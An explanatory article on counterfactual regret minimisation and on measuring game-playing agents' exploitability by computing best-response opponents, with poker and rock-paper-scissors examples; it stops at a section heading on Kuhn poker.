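# Testing AI agents against their worst-case opponent with counterfactual regret minimisation

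## What does it mean to test an agent against its worst-case opponent?

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) is a family of algorithms that compute strategies for games in which the players hide information from each other. Poker is the usual example. A CFR program plays the game against itself many times and adjusts its choices at every decision point. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, its average strategy approaches one that no opponent can beat in the long run. In 2015 a team that included Neil Burch, then at the University of Alberta, used a fast variant of CFR to solve heads-up (two-player) limit Texas hold'em. In *Time and Space* (2017), Burch describes the game as the first competitively played game with hidden information that anyone had solved.

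Matches against other programs gave the people who built these programs only part of the answer to how good a finished strategy was, so they also computed the opponent that would win the most from it. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, call worst-case performance a fundamental criterion for evaluating an AI technique. The calculation works on any fixed strategy, whether or not CFR produced it. A tester can therefore hold fixed the behaviour of an AI agent built another way and use the same tools to look for the opponent that hurts it most. That opponent is the attacker, and the AI system it plays against is the tested agent.

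### Games with hidden information

In heads-up Texas hold'em, each player receives two private cards. One player must first put in a small forced bet (the small blind) and the other a bet twice as large (the big blind). Four rounds of betting follow, with public cards dealt between rounds. A player can fold and give up the pot, match the opponent's bet, or raise it. If nobody folds, the better hand wins the pot.

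Game theorists draw such a game as a tree. Each node is a history, the sequence of everything that has happened since the start, including the dealing of private cards. Moves that neither player makes, such as dealing the cards, are assigned to a "chance player" that acts with fixed, known probabilities. Each path through the tree ends in a payoff for both players. Poker is a zero-sum game because one player wins the chips the other loses, so the two payoffs always add up to zero.

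The players do not see the full history. A poker player who holds a pair of queens and faces a raise cannot tell whether the opponent has aces or a weak hand. The histories that a player cannot tell apart when it has to act form an information set, and the player must behave the same way in all of them. A policy, or strategy, gives a probability for each legal action at each information set. The theory usually assumes perfect recall, which means that no player forgets what it has seen or done.

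Testing an agent against its worst-case opponent doesn't depend on how the agent makes its choices. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) treats language models as policies over the information sets of five small games.

Burch uses a toy version of poker to show how hidden information affects good play. The first player receives a jack or a king with equal chance. The second player always holds a queen, and both players know this. The first player always bets with a king. With a jack, the first player can check, which loses 1 chip, or bluff by betting. If the first player bets, the second player can fold and lose 1 chip, or call, in which case the player with the higher card wins 2 chips.

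If the first player never bluffs, a bet always means a king, so the second player folds to every bet and the first player breaks even. If the first player bluffs with every jack, the second player calls every bet and the first player again breaks even. If the first player bluffs with one jack in three, it earns a third of a chip per hand on average, whether the second player folds or calls. A good poker policy usually has to randomise like this, and the exact probabilities matter, whereas in chess there is always a best policy that picks a single move in each position.

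### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

Player 1 wins $u_1(\sigma_1, \sigma_2)$ on average when it follows policy $\sigma_1$ and player 2 follows $\sigma_2$. A best response to $\sigma_1$ is a policy that maximises player 2's average winnings against $\sigma_1$. Because the game is zero-sum, that policy also minimises player 1's average winnings.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing its own policy alone. By the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, the most that player 1 can guarantee itself against any opponent in a two-player zero-sum game equals the least to which player 2 can hold it. This amount is the game value, $v_1$ for player 1 and $v_2 = -v_1$ for player 2. Such a game may have many equilibria, but they all share this value. In the toy game, the first player's value is one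 third of a chip.

The exploitability of a single policy is its shortfall from the game value when it meets a best response:

$$\text{expl}(\sigma_1) = v_1 - \min_{\sigma_2} u_1(\sigma_1, \sigma_2)$$

For the toy game the calculation fits in a small table. The entries are the first player's average winnings in chips per hand.

| First player's policy with a jack | Opponent always folds to a bet | Opponent always calls | Worst case | Exploitability |
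|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Bluffs one time in three | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Always bluffs | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

The formula is hard to use in practice because it requires the game value. The second player in the toy game loses a third of a chip per hand even with perfect play because it sits in the worse seat, so a loss alone doesn't prove that it played imperfectly. In a large game, nobody knows the value of a seat without first solving the game.

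The way round this is to let the tested agent play both seats. A policy for each seat makes a pair $\sigma = (\sigma_1, \sigma_2)$, and the quantity called NashConv adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response:

$$\text{NashConv}(\sigma) = \Big(\max_{\tau_1} u_1(\tau_1, \sigma_2) - u_1(\sigma_1, \sigma_2)\Big) + \Big(\max_{\tau_2} u_2(\sigma_1, \tau_2) - u_2(\sigma_1, \sigma_2)\Big)$$

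Here $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the policies that each player could switch to. The subtracted terms are what the two players earn against each other, which sum to zero in a zero-sum game. This leaves the attacker's winnings from one seat plus its winnings from the other, and half of that sum is the exploitability of the pair. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, interpret exploitability as the average return of a worst-case opponent that plays each seat half the time.

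In the toy game, the two routes give the same result for an agent that never bluffs as first player and always calls as second player. From the second seat, the best attacker wins 0 from this agent. From the first seat, the best attacker checks its jacks, bets its kings and wins half a chip, so the average is a quarter of a chip. Measured against the game value, the agent falls short by 1/3 in one seat and 1/6 in the other, which also averages to a quarter.

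Poker researchers usually report such losses in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/h). A player that folds every hand loses 500 as small blind and 1,000 as big blind, an average of 750 mbb/h, which is a useful reference point for judging other losses. Comparing figures across papers requires knowing whether each one is NashConv or exploitability, since NashConv is twice exploitability.

An agent with zero exploitability cannot lose on average to any opponent, provided it plays both seats equally often. It may not win much, though. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, points out that an equilibrium policy can fail to take advantage of an opponent's mistakes, even large ones.

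### Why a good record proves little

Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example. It counts as a game with hidden information because each player chooses without seeing the other's choice. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The equilibrium policy plays each throw a third of the time, and the game value is 0.

A player that always throws rock breaks even on average against the equilibrium player, winning a third of the throws, losing a third and drawing the rest. Against an opponent that always throws paper, it loses every time, so its exploitability is 1 per throw, the highest the game allows. Testing an agent against a near-perfect player can therefore miss a severe weakness, because that player's strategy isn't designed to exploit it.

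Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, using 43 programs from old tournaments, some of them deliberately weak. Each match lasts 1,000 throws, and most of the programs try to predict the opponent from its earlier throws.

| Player | Average score against the 43 programs | Loss to its worst opponent among them |
|---|---|---|
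| Always rock | −610 | 1,000 |
| Uniformly random | 0 | 9 |
| Shofar | 152 | 17 |
| PhasenBott | 232 | 112 |
| Greenberg | 288 | 4 |

PhasenBott has a much better average than Shofar but does much worse in its worst case. Greenberg, which won the second tournament, does well on both measures. The averages depend on which programs entered. Always-rock scores −610 because many of the programs detect its pattern. Against nine players that always throw scissors and one that always throws paper, always-rock would win nine of its ten matches, but its exploitability would still be 1 per throw.

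Elo ratings, the standard way of ranking chess players and many AI systems, have the same problem. Elo gives each player one number and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers, so a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. This works only if skill is transitive, meaning that whoever beats a strong player also beats weaker ones. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) note in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that always-rock, always-paper and always-scissors all receive the same rating, so Elo predicts an even contest between any two of them, even though the same one wins every time.

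Cycles also occur in serious games. Balduzzi and colleagues compared two versions of AlphaGo and an older Go program, Zen. The version using AlphaGo's value network beat the version using its policy network 70% of the time, the policy-network version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value-network version 60% of the time. Elo ratings favoured the wrong side in two of the three pairings. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites a similar failure of transitivity in records of human chess, the game Arpad Elo designed the system for.

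Balduzzi and colleagues also show that a player's rating rises if someone adds copies of an opponent it beats. The copies need not be exact, so this can happen by accident when a developer enters several versions of one system. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) examines the same weakness in rating language models. Some rating methods ignore duplicates, and *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends them to games with any number of players and mixed motives. These methods still use only the strategies entered. If the pool contains no paper player, reweighting its results can't reveal that always-rock loses to paper.

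A tester can get closer to the worst case by using the worst result in the pool instead of the average. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) partly uses this method to evaluate agents for the video game StarCraft II, and notes that a Nash equilibrium would get the best possible score if the pool held every mixed strategy in the game. Real pools hold far fewer strategies. Lanctot and colleagues used reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) to train eight attackers against each of their 43 programs, and kept the best result for each program. These attackers won 420 per match on average, while the most damaging opponent already in the pool won 316. Even this varied pool therefore missed about a quarter of the damage that the trained attackers found.

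### The test, and the access it needs

The tester freezes the agent's policy, searches for the attacker that wins the most from it, and reports how much the agent loses and the line of play that caused the loss.

An agent with a frozen policy can still react to events. Greenberg responds to everything its opponent has thrown so far in the match, but its rule for responding stays the same, and the earlier throws are part of the information set. Because the rule is fixed, the agent is part of the attacker's environment, much like the deck in a card game, and finding the best attacker becomes a one-player problem.

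The line of play matters because exploitability alone can mislead. Schmid compares a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever sequence of moves with a program that always resigns. Both have the same exploitability, but a developer would want to know which one they were testing. There is always a best response that does not randomise, so the tester can record the attack as a definite action for each situation.

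Unless the search is exhaustive, the loss it finds is only a lower bound on the worst case, because a stronger attacker may exist. A small loss may therefore mean that the agent is robust or that the search found a poor attacker. Sampling noise can also make the measured loss larger than the true worst case. The uniformly random player in the rock-paper-scissors table has a true exploitability of 0, but its measured loss was 9. Lanctot and colleagues attribute this partly to taking the maximum over many noisy estimates. Choosing the attacker on one batch of games and measuring the agent's loss to it on another guards against the bias from taking the maximum.

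Testing agents in this way draws on two existing lines of work, poker solving and adversarial testing of learned agents. Poker solving supplied the definitions above and the algorithms that compute best responses. Adversarial testing grew out of the discovery that neural networks can fail badly on inputs unlike their training data. An agent that learns by playing against itself sees only a certain range of play, and an opponent can take it outside that range with legal moves. *Approximate Exploitability* (2022) combined the two by using search and deep reinforcement learning to train an attacker against a frozen agent, then reporting the result on the scale poker researchers use.

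Researchers have since used exploitability to test agents that were not trained to minimise it. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, a language model evolved game-playing programs piece by piece. Adding an evolved component for guessing the hidden state raised exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc poker, a game with a six-card deck, and from 0.47 to 0.57 in Liar's Dice.

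The tester's access to the agent limits how much of this they can do. With full policy access, they can read the agent's action probabilities at every information set, either from a stored table or by running the agent's code throughout the game tree. If the game is small enough, they can then compute an exact best response and, from it, the agent's true exploitability.

With query access, the tester can get the agent's action probabilities at any information set, but cannot go through every information set. These probabilities still let the attacker infer what the agent is hiding. If an agent raises 90% of the time with a strong hand and 10% of the time with a weak one, a raise multiplies the odds of a strong hand by nine. The attacker in *Approximate Exploitability* does this calculation exactly, using Bayes' rule, before it searches for a move.

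A tester with play-only access sees only which actions the agent takes. A single raise gives little indication of whether the agent always raises in that situation or does so one time in ten. For a "black box" that returns only actions, *Approximate Exploitability* suggests either presenting the same situation repeatedly and counting the actions, or training a model to imitate the agent. Both methods give an estimate of the probabilities, and the resulting attack still yields a valid lower bound once the tester measures it against the real agent. But a tester who can only play may have trouble returning to the same situation, because the cards and the agent's choices determine which parts of the game come up.

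## How does counterfactual regret minimisation find a strategy?

In each iteration of self-play, a CFR program calculates how much better each action would have done than its current strategy at each information set, then shifts probability towards the actions that would have done better. If a tester freezes one side's strategy, the same procedure searches for an attacker against that side.

Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007) introduced the algorithm in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. Game theorists already knew that two players approach an equilibrium of a zero-sum game if both keep their regret low, where regret is how much better a player would have done with the best fixed alternative. But methods that choose among complete plans are impractical for large games, because they need an entry for every plan, and a player with just 30 yes-or-no decisions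 has about a billion plans. Zinkevich and colleagues instead put a small, independent learner at each information set and proved that low regret at every information set means low regret in the whole game.

### One iteration, step by step

Suppose the players follow the policies $\sigma$. The probability of reaching a history $h$ is the product of the probabilities of all the actions that lead to it. It splits into two factors:

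$$\pi^\sigma(h) = \pi_i^\sigma(h)\,\pi_{-i}^\sigma(h)$$

The factor $\pi_i^\sigma(h)$ comes from player $i$'s own actions, and $\pi_{-i}^\sigma(h)$ comes from the opponent's actions and the deal of the cards.

The counterfactual value of action $a$ at information set $I$ uses only the second factor to weight the histories in $I$:

$$v_i^\sigma(I,a) = \sum_{h \in I} \pi_{-i}^\sigma(h) \sum_{z} \pi^\sigma(ha \to z)\,u_i(z)$$

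Here $z$ runs over the endings that can follow once the player takes action $a$ at $h$, $\pi^\sigma(ha \to z)$ is the probability of getting from there to $z$, and $u_i(z)$ is the payoff. The counterfactual value is what the action earns on average, multiplied by the chance that the player would have reached $I$ if it had been trying to, which is why it is called "counterfactual". A player that currently never raises has zero probability of reaching any situation that follows its own raise. If the formula included that zero, the program could never learn whether raising was a good idea. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives this as the reason for leaving out the player's own probability.

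The value of the information set under the current policy is the average over actions, $v_i^\sigma(I) = \sum_a \sigma_i(I,a)\,v_i^\sigma(I,a)$. The instantaneous regret of an action is the difference between its value and that average, and the cumulative regret adds up these differences over all iterations so far:

$$r^t(I,a) = v_i^{\sigma^t}(I,a) - v_i^{\sigma^t}(I), \qquad R^T(I,a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r^t(I,a)$$

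The next policy comes from a rule called regret matching. It ignores actions with negative cumulative regret and plays the others in proportion to their regret:

$$\sigma_i^{T+1}(I,a) = \frac{\max(R^T(I,a),\,0)}{\sum_{b} \max(R^T(I,b),\,0)}$$

If no action has positive regret, the player chooses uniformly at random. Regret matching has no settings to tune, which is one reason Burch gives for CFR's popularity.

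In the toy poker game from the previous section, the only two real decisions are whether the first player bluffs with a jack and whether the second player calls a bet. The table shows the first four iterations, with each action's cumulative regret at the end of the iteration.

| Iteration | Chance of bluffing | Chance of calling | Check | Bluff | Fold | Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/8 | 1/8 | −1/8 | 1/8 |
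| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3/8 | 1/8 | −9/8 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 | −1/4 | −1 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | −3/4 | −1/2 | 1/8 |

In iteration 1, both players choose at random. The first player receives a jack half the time, so checking, which loses 1 chip, has a counterfactual value of −1/2. A bluff wins 1 chip if the opponent folds and loses 2 if the opponent calls, so its value is −1/4. The average of the two is −3/8, which gives bluffing a regret of 1/8 and checking a regret of −1/8. In iteration 2, the first player therefore always bluffs. The second player always calls, for similar reasons, so each bluff loses 2 chips.

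By iteration 4 the first player has stopped bluffing, so the second player should fold to every bet. The second player keeps calling until iteration 7, because folding built up a large negative regret in iteration 2. Once the second player starts folding, bluffing becomes profitable again. The two policies cycle around the equilibrium, in which the first player bluffs with a third of its jacks and the second player calls two thirds of bets.

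### Why the output is an average

The average over all iterations does approach the equilibrium, and this average is what CFR returns:

$$\bar{\sigma}_i^T(I,a) = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \pi_i^{\sigma^t}(I)\,\sigma_i^t(I,a)}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \pi_i^{\sigma^t}(I)}$$

The weight $\pi_i^{\sigma^t}(I)$ is the probability that player $i$, following the policy from iteration $t$, makes the choices that lead to $I$. A player whose policy folds 99 hands in 100 at the first chance rarely reaches later betting rounds, so that policy's behaviour there should count for little. With these weights, playing the average policy gives the same results as picking one of the $T$ policies at random before each hand and following it to the end.

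Tracking the average takes extra memory, because a plain implementation stores two numbers for every action at every information set, one for the regret and one for the average. Burch found that the latest policy, which can be computed from the regrets alone, improved much more slowly in most games. In Leduc poker, the exploitability of CFR's average policy fell roughly as $T^{-0.66}$, and that of its latest policy as $T^{-0.33}$. The exception was heads-up limit hold'em, the largest game Burch tried. Cepheus, the strategy that solved it, is the latest policy of a CFR+ run, not an average.

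Researchers are still looking for methods whose latest policy provably converges. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (Li and Huang, 2026) proves that the latest policy converges under a modified rule in matrix games, where each player makes a single simultaneous choice. The predicted convergence rates matched the measured ones across 240 random games.

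### Why it works

Over $T$ iterations, a player's total regret is the most it could have gained by using one fixed policy throughout:

$$R_i^T = \max_{\sigma_i'} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ u_i(\sigma_i', \sigma_{-i}^t) - u_i(\sigma^t) \right]$$

Here $\sigma_{-i}^t$ is the other player's policy in iteration $t$. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that the regrets at the separate information sets limit this total:

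$$R_i^T \le \sum_{I} \max\left(0,\ \max_a R^T(I,a)\right)$$

To see why, take any fixed alternative $\sigma_i'$ and substitute it for the policies the player actually used, one information set at a time. The total gain over all iterations then splits exactly into

$$\sum_{I} \pi_i^{\sigma'}(I) \sum_a \sigma_i'(I,a)\,R^T(I,a)$$

The probability $\pi_i^{\sigma'}(I)$ is at most 1, and the inner sum, a weighted average of regrets, can't exceed the largest regret at $I$. Replacing each term by its largest possible value gives the bound. This argument requires perfect recall, which ensures that the player's own probability of reaching $I$ is the same for every history in $I$.

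Regret matching keeps each term small. Treat the positive regrets at an information set as the coordinates of an arrow. Because the policy is proportional to those coordinates, and the policy's own average regret in any iteration is zero, each new set of regrets is at right angles to the arrow. By Pythagoras, the squared length grows by at most the squared length of the addition. If payoffs span a range $\Delta$ and there are at most $|A|$ actions, the squared length after $T$ iterations is at most $\Delta^2 |A| T$. The largest regret is therefore at most $\Delta\sqrt{|A|T}$. Adding up over the player's $|\mathcal{I}_i|$ information sets and dividing by $T$ gives the average regret:

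$$\frac{R_i^T}{T} \le \frac{\Delta\,|\mathcal{I}_i|\sqrt{|A|}}{\sqrt{T}}$$

Four times as many iterations halve the bound.

The other result connects regret to equilibrium. If both players' average regret is at most $e$ in a two-player zero-sum game, their average policies form a $2e$-equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than $2e$ by switching. The proof adds the two average regrets together. What the players actually earned in each iteration sums to zero, so those terms cancel and leave

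$$\frac{R_1^T + R_2^T}{T} = \max_{\sigma_1'} u_1(\sigma_1', \bar{\sigma}_2^T) + \max_{\sigma_2'} u_2(\bar{\sigma}_1^T, \sigma_2')$$

The right-hand side is the NashConv of the average policies. It is at most $2e$, and neither player's possible gain is negative, so neither gain can exceed $2e$. The exploitability of the pair is half of NashConv, so it is at most $e$.

These bounds are far too loose to determine when to stop. Burch tightened the bound for the first seat in limit hold'em from about 112 million times $\sqrt{T}$ big blinds to 4,230 times $\sqrt{T}$. But a player can't accumulate more than 48 big blinds of regret per iteration, so even the improved bound is uninformative before iteration 7,767, and the run that produced Cepheus took only 1,579 iterations. In practice, developers compute a best response from time to time and stop when exploitability is low enough. Each check takes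 about as much computation as one CFR iteration.

### CFR+

CFR+, which Oskari Tammelin introduced in 2014, makes three changes. It resets negative cumulative regrets to zero after every iteration:

$$R^t(I,a) = \max\left(R^{t-1}(I,a) + r^t(I,a),\ 0\right)$$

It also gives iteration $t$ a weight of $t$ in the average, so that the poor early policies count for less, and it updates the players in turn instead of at the same time. In the toy game, resetting the regrets alone makes the second player start folding in iteration 4 instead of 7, because folding no longer has a large negative regret that later gains must first cancel.

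CFR+ has a slightly worse proven worst-case bound than CFR, but it performs much better in practice. In Leduc poker, Burch measured the exploitability of CFR+ falling as $T^{-1.52}$, and estimated that CFR would need more than 7 million iterations to match 1,000 of CFR+. The two performed similarly in very small games. Burch conjectures that the advantage of CFR+ is temporary in every game, because the two update rules become identical once all the regrets are positive.

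Much of the gain comes from updating the players in turn. When Burch updated both players at once, CFR+'s convergence rate in Leduc dropped to $T^{-0.60}$. Li and Huang (2026) report in *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?* that alternation often speeds up convergence by one to two orders of magnitude, and that nobody has fully explained why. A common explanation is that the second player benefits from a perfect forecast of the first player's move. Li and Huang tested this by giving a simultaneous version the same information as a temporary forecast. On a family of two-action games, that version ended between 5 and 154 times further from equilibrium than the alternating version.

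Later variants adjust the same formulas. Discounted CFR shrinks old regrets before adding new ones, and predictive CFR+ computes its next policy using the latest regrets as a prediction of the next ones.

### Sampling part of the tree

Each iteration of CFR or CFR+ visits the whole game tree, which is impractical in a large game. Monte Carlo CFR, which Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues (2009) set out in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games*, visits only a random part of the tree on each iteration. One version, external sampling, tries every action of one player but samples a single action for the opponent and for chance. Another, outcome sampling, follows a single play of the game from start to finish, and needs only the record of each play rather than a model of the game.

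The program divides each sampled regret by the probability of sampling it, which keeps the regrets correct on average. If it visits an information set one time in a hundred, it multiplies the regrets it computes there by a hundred. This makes the estimates noisy, so the program needs more iterations, but each iteration takes so little time that the program often converges much faster overall. The square-root bound still holds with high probability, though with a larger constant.

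Zinkevich and colleagues had already used a version that samples only the cards. Each iteration visited 18,496 of the 1.65 trillion game states. After 200 million iterations it had visited each state fewer than 2.5 times on average, yet the strategy lost less than 13 mbb/h to the best response within their simplified game.

Developers can reduce the noise with a baseline, a prediction of each action's value, so that sampling only has to correct the prediction's error. Schmid reports that this sped up convergence by orders of magnitude. But sampling doesn't combine well with CFR+. Burch and colleagues tried and failed to build a sampled version that beat ordinary Monte Carlo CFR. Burch attributes this to each iteration updating only a small part of the tree, which loses most of the benefit of alternation.

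### Abstraction

Sampling reduces computing time but not memory use. Limit hold'em has about $3.19 \times 10^{14}$ information sets. Burch calculates that a full strategy takes up 131 terabytes, even after merging situations that differ only in the names of the suits. Solvers therefore needed an abstraction, which is a smaller version of the game. They solve the smaller game and use its strategy to play the full one.

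Zinkevich and colleagues simplified the game by grouping hands, but kept all the betting. They sorted the starting hands into ten equal buckets by a measure of strength that favours hands with uncertain prospects, and split every bucket into ten more in each later round. The program had to play all hands with the same sequence of buckets in the same way, which left 57 million information sets. Two billion iterations, which took less than 14 days on four processors, produced a strategy that lost 2.2 mbb/h to a best response.

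That best response was also limited to the small game and could not distinguish between hands in the same bucket. A real attacker can, so the strategy could lose more than 2.2 mbb/h in real poker. Finer abstractions have usually helped. For instance, the ten-bucket strategy beat a five-bucket one by 20 mbb/h. But refining an abstraction can also make the resulting strategy more exploitable in the full game.

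In no-limit poker, where players can bet any amount, abstractions also remove most bet sizes. If the opponent bets an amount that the small game lacks, the program has to guess which of its stored situations is closest. Brown, Lerer and colleagues (2019) also point out in *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* that designing an abstraction is circular, because designers need to know which situations call for similar play, and finding that out requires the equilibrium they are trying to compute.

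### Neural networks in place of the table

Brown and colleagues developed Deep CFR, which replaces the table of regrets with a neural network that generalises across similar situations. In each iteration, the program samples part of the tree, saves the resulting regrets in a memory, and trains a new network to predict the average of the saved regrets. It then applies regret matching to the network's predictions to get the policy for the next iteration. A second network learns the average policy from a separate memory.

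For flop hold'em, a two-round version of poker with more than a billion information sets, the network had only 98,948 parameters, but each memory could hold up to 40 million information sets. When a full memory discarded its oldest entries, exploitability began to rise again, so the program had to keep a random sample from all iterations instead.

Deep CFR reached a NashConv of 37 mbb/h in flop hold'em, compared with 47 for neural fictitious self-play, an earlier method that trains networks to respond to an opponent's average past play. This was about as good as an abstraction with 3.6 million buckets, and needed much less knowledge of poker. However, Deep CFR has a weaker guarantee because prediction errors don't average out. The bound on average regret stops falling at a level that depends on the network's error, however long the program runs.

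Neural versions that learn from single plays of the game also suffer from sampling noise. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, compare several remedies. The DREAM algorithm trains a baseline network to reduce the noise. ESCHER computes regrets directly from a learned value function. This avoids dividing by small probabilities, but the value function takes a long time to train accurately. Their own method uses a DREAM-style baseline and updates the previous network's regrets instead of relearning them from scratch, so it can empty its regret memory after every iteration. It still keeps a long-term memory for the average policy.

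In most of the eight small games tested, this method lowered exploitability faster than DREAM and a single-play version of Deep CFR. In flop hold'em, Xu and colleagues measured only winnings against five rule-based opponents. Their method won 11.6 chips per game on average, while DREAM lost 2.0 and the single-play Deep CFR lost 7.8. Those results don't show how any of the three would do against its worst-case opponent.

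### More than two players, or payoffs that do not cancel

The bound on a single player's regret holds in any game with perfect recall, because it doesn't depend on what the other players do or want. But inferring an equilibrium from low regret requires two players and payoffs that sum to zero.

A small example shows how it fails. Two players score 2 each if both choose left, 1 each if both choose right, and nothing otherwise. Suppose both choose left in odd rounds and right in even rounds. Each earns 1.5 per round, and always choosing left would have earned only 1, so neither has any positive regret. But each player's average policy is an even mix of left and right. If they play those policies independently, each earns 0.75 per round on average, and the policies are not an equilibrium because either player could raise that to 1 by always choosing left.

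In such games, low regret guarantees only a weaker condition, called a coarse correlated equilibrium. This means that, over the players' joint record of play, no player would have gained by committing to one fixed policy while the others played as they did. That record may depend on coordination that separate policies can't reproduce.

Even an exact Nash equilibrium offers less protection here. Burch notes that equilibria can differ in value, and that a player who follows one may do badly if the others follow another. Computing an equilibrium is also much harder. CFR can still produce strong players without these guarantees. Pluribus reached a superhuman level in multiplayer poker in 2019, starting from a strategy its designers computed with Monte Carlo CFR. The evidence for its strength comes from its matches, since no theorem limits how much worst-case opponents could win from it.

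## What happens when the solver faces one frozen policy?

In CFR self-play, each player responds to an opponent whose policy changes after every iteration. If a tester freezes one player's policy, the other faces a fixed opponent, which reduces the game to a simpler problem with a single decision-maker.

### Reducing the game to one player

Once the agent is frozen, its choices are chance events to the attacker, like the deal of the cards. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) describes this step as absorbing the opponents' behaviour into the environment. The attacker then faces a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single decision-maker that moves between states, chooses an action in each one and collects rewards.

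The states are the attacker's information sets. Let $\pi_{-i}(I)$ be the sum of $\pi_{-i}(h)$ over the histories in $I$. This is the probability that the cards and the agent's choices allow the attacker, player $i$, to reach $I$ if it tries to. If the attacker takes action $a$ at $I$, the probability that its next decision comes at $I'$ is

$$P(I' \mid I, a) = \frac{\pi_{-i}(I')}{\pi_{-i}(I)}$$

The attacker's own probabilities don't appear in this formula because, with perfect recall, they are the same for every history in $I$ and cancel. The transition probabilities therefore stay the same however the attacker changes its policy. In a fixed environment like this, mixing two actions can't have a higher expected value than the better of the two, so some best response never randomises. The fixed environment also lets a tester train an attacker with ordinary reinforcement learning, as *Approximate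 Exploitability* does.

The reduction still works if the agent draws one of several policies at random before a match and keeps to it. The attacker can't see which policy it faces, so part of the state is hidden. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (2025) shows that if each policy depends on only a fixed number of past steps, finding a best response amounts to solving a partially observable Markov decision process. But an attacker that remembers the whole match already has all the available evidence about which policy the agent drew. Harold Kuhn proved that, for a player with perfect recall, a random choice among whole policies has the same effect as one policy that randomises at each information set. The tester can therefore treat the mixture as a single frozen policy whose information sets cover the entire match.

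The problem can still be hard with only one player left. *Computing Nash Equilibria in Multiplayer DAG-Structured Stochastic Games with Persistent Imperfect Information* (2020) notes that solving a partially observable process is PSPACE-complete even when play has a fixed length, and that the main algorithms typically take exponential time. The PSPACE result is relative to the size of a compact description of the rules. The exact method described below takes time proportional to the size of the game tree, which can be exponentially larger than that description.

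### Running CFR for the attacker alone

Suppose a tester runs CFR for the attacker, as player 1, and never updates the agent's policy $\sigma_2$. The best fixed alternative now earns the same amount in every iteration, so the attacker's total regret becomes

$$R_1^T = T \max_{\sigma_1'} u_1(\sigma_1', \sigma_2) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_1(\sigma_1^t, \sigma_2)$$

The average policy earns the average of what the $T$ policies earned, so dividing by $T$ gives

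$$\max_{\sigma_1'} u_1(\sigma_1', \sigma_2) - u_1(\bar{\sigma}_1^T, \sigma_2) = \frac{R_1^T}{T}$$

The left-hand side is how much less the average policy earns than a best response, and it exactly equals the average regret $e$. Zinkevich and colleagues proved a regret bound that holds whatever the opponent does, so $e$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$.

Unlike the self-play result, this proof also covers games that have more than two players or aren't zero-sum. *Learning in games* (Farina, 2024) states the general version that if the other players draw their strategies independently from the same fixed distribution each round, the average strategy of any regret-minimising player converges to a best response, even if that player doesn't know the distribution. In a game that isn't zero-sum, however, the strategy that maximises the attacker's payoff may not be the one that hurts the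 agent most. A tester who wants to find the most harmful strategy can define the attacker's payoff as the agent's loss, since the frozen agent won't react to the change.

The tester doesn't need to keep the average either. If the average of the $T$ policies is within $e$ of the best value, at least one of them must be too, so the tester can measure each policy against the agent and keep the best. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) notes that CFR's current policy also converges when the opponent is fixed.

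### The exact answer in one pass

If the tester can read the agent's whole policy and the game tree is small enough to search in full, CFR is unnecessary. A single pass of backward induction over the tree gives an exact best response by solving the last decisions first, then using their values to solve the earlier ones.

Johanson and colleagues describe the conventional version. On the way down the tree, the program multiplies together the probabilities of the deals and of the agent's choices, which gives $\pi_{-i}(h)$ for each history. At each ending, it multiplies the attacker's payoff by the probability of getting there and adds up the results for the endings that the attacker can't tell apart. On the way back up, it chooses the action with the highest total at each of the attacker's information sets, and adds up the totals below every chance event and every choice by the agent. For an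 information set $I$, this gives

$$V(I) = \max_a \left[ \sum_{z} \pi_{-i}(z)\,u_i(z) + \sum_{I'} V(I') \right]$$

Here $z$ runs over the endings that can follow action $a$ without another decision by the attacker, and $I'$ runs over the information sets where the attacker may decide next. The walk visits each game state once, and the total at the root is the value of the best response.

The downward part is unnecessary in chess, where the best move depends only on how the opponent will play from the current position. With hidden information, it also depends on how the opponent played earlier. Schmid illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors in which the second player chooses after the first but without seeing the first player's throw. The second player has one information set containing three histories, so the value of throwing rock depends on how often the first player chooses each option.

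Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025) point out in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* that when the opponent is fixed everywhere, backward induction finds a best response in one pass, so iterative methods such as CFR are no longer needed. A single backward pass can't find an equilibrium, because the opponent's later choices depend on the player's earlier ones, and so the values at the bottom of the tree depend on the policy at the top. One CFR iteration takes about as much computation as a best-response pass, so a thousand iterations against a readable agent take roughly a thousand times as much, and the answer may still be approximate.

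### An example in Kuhn poker

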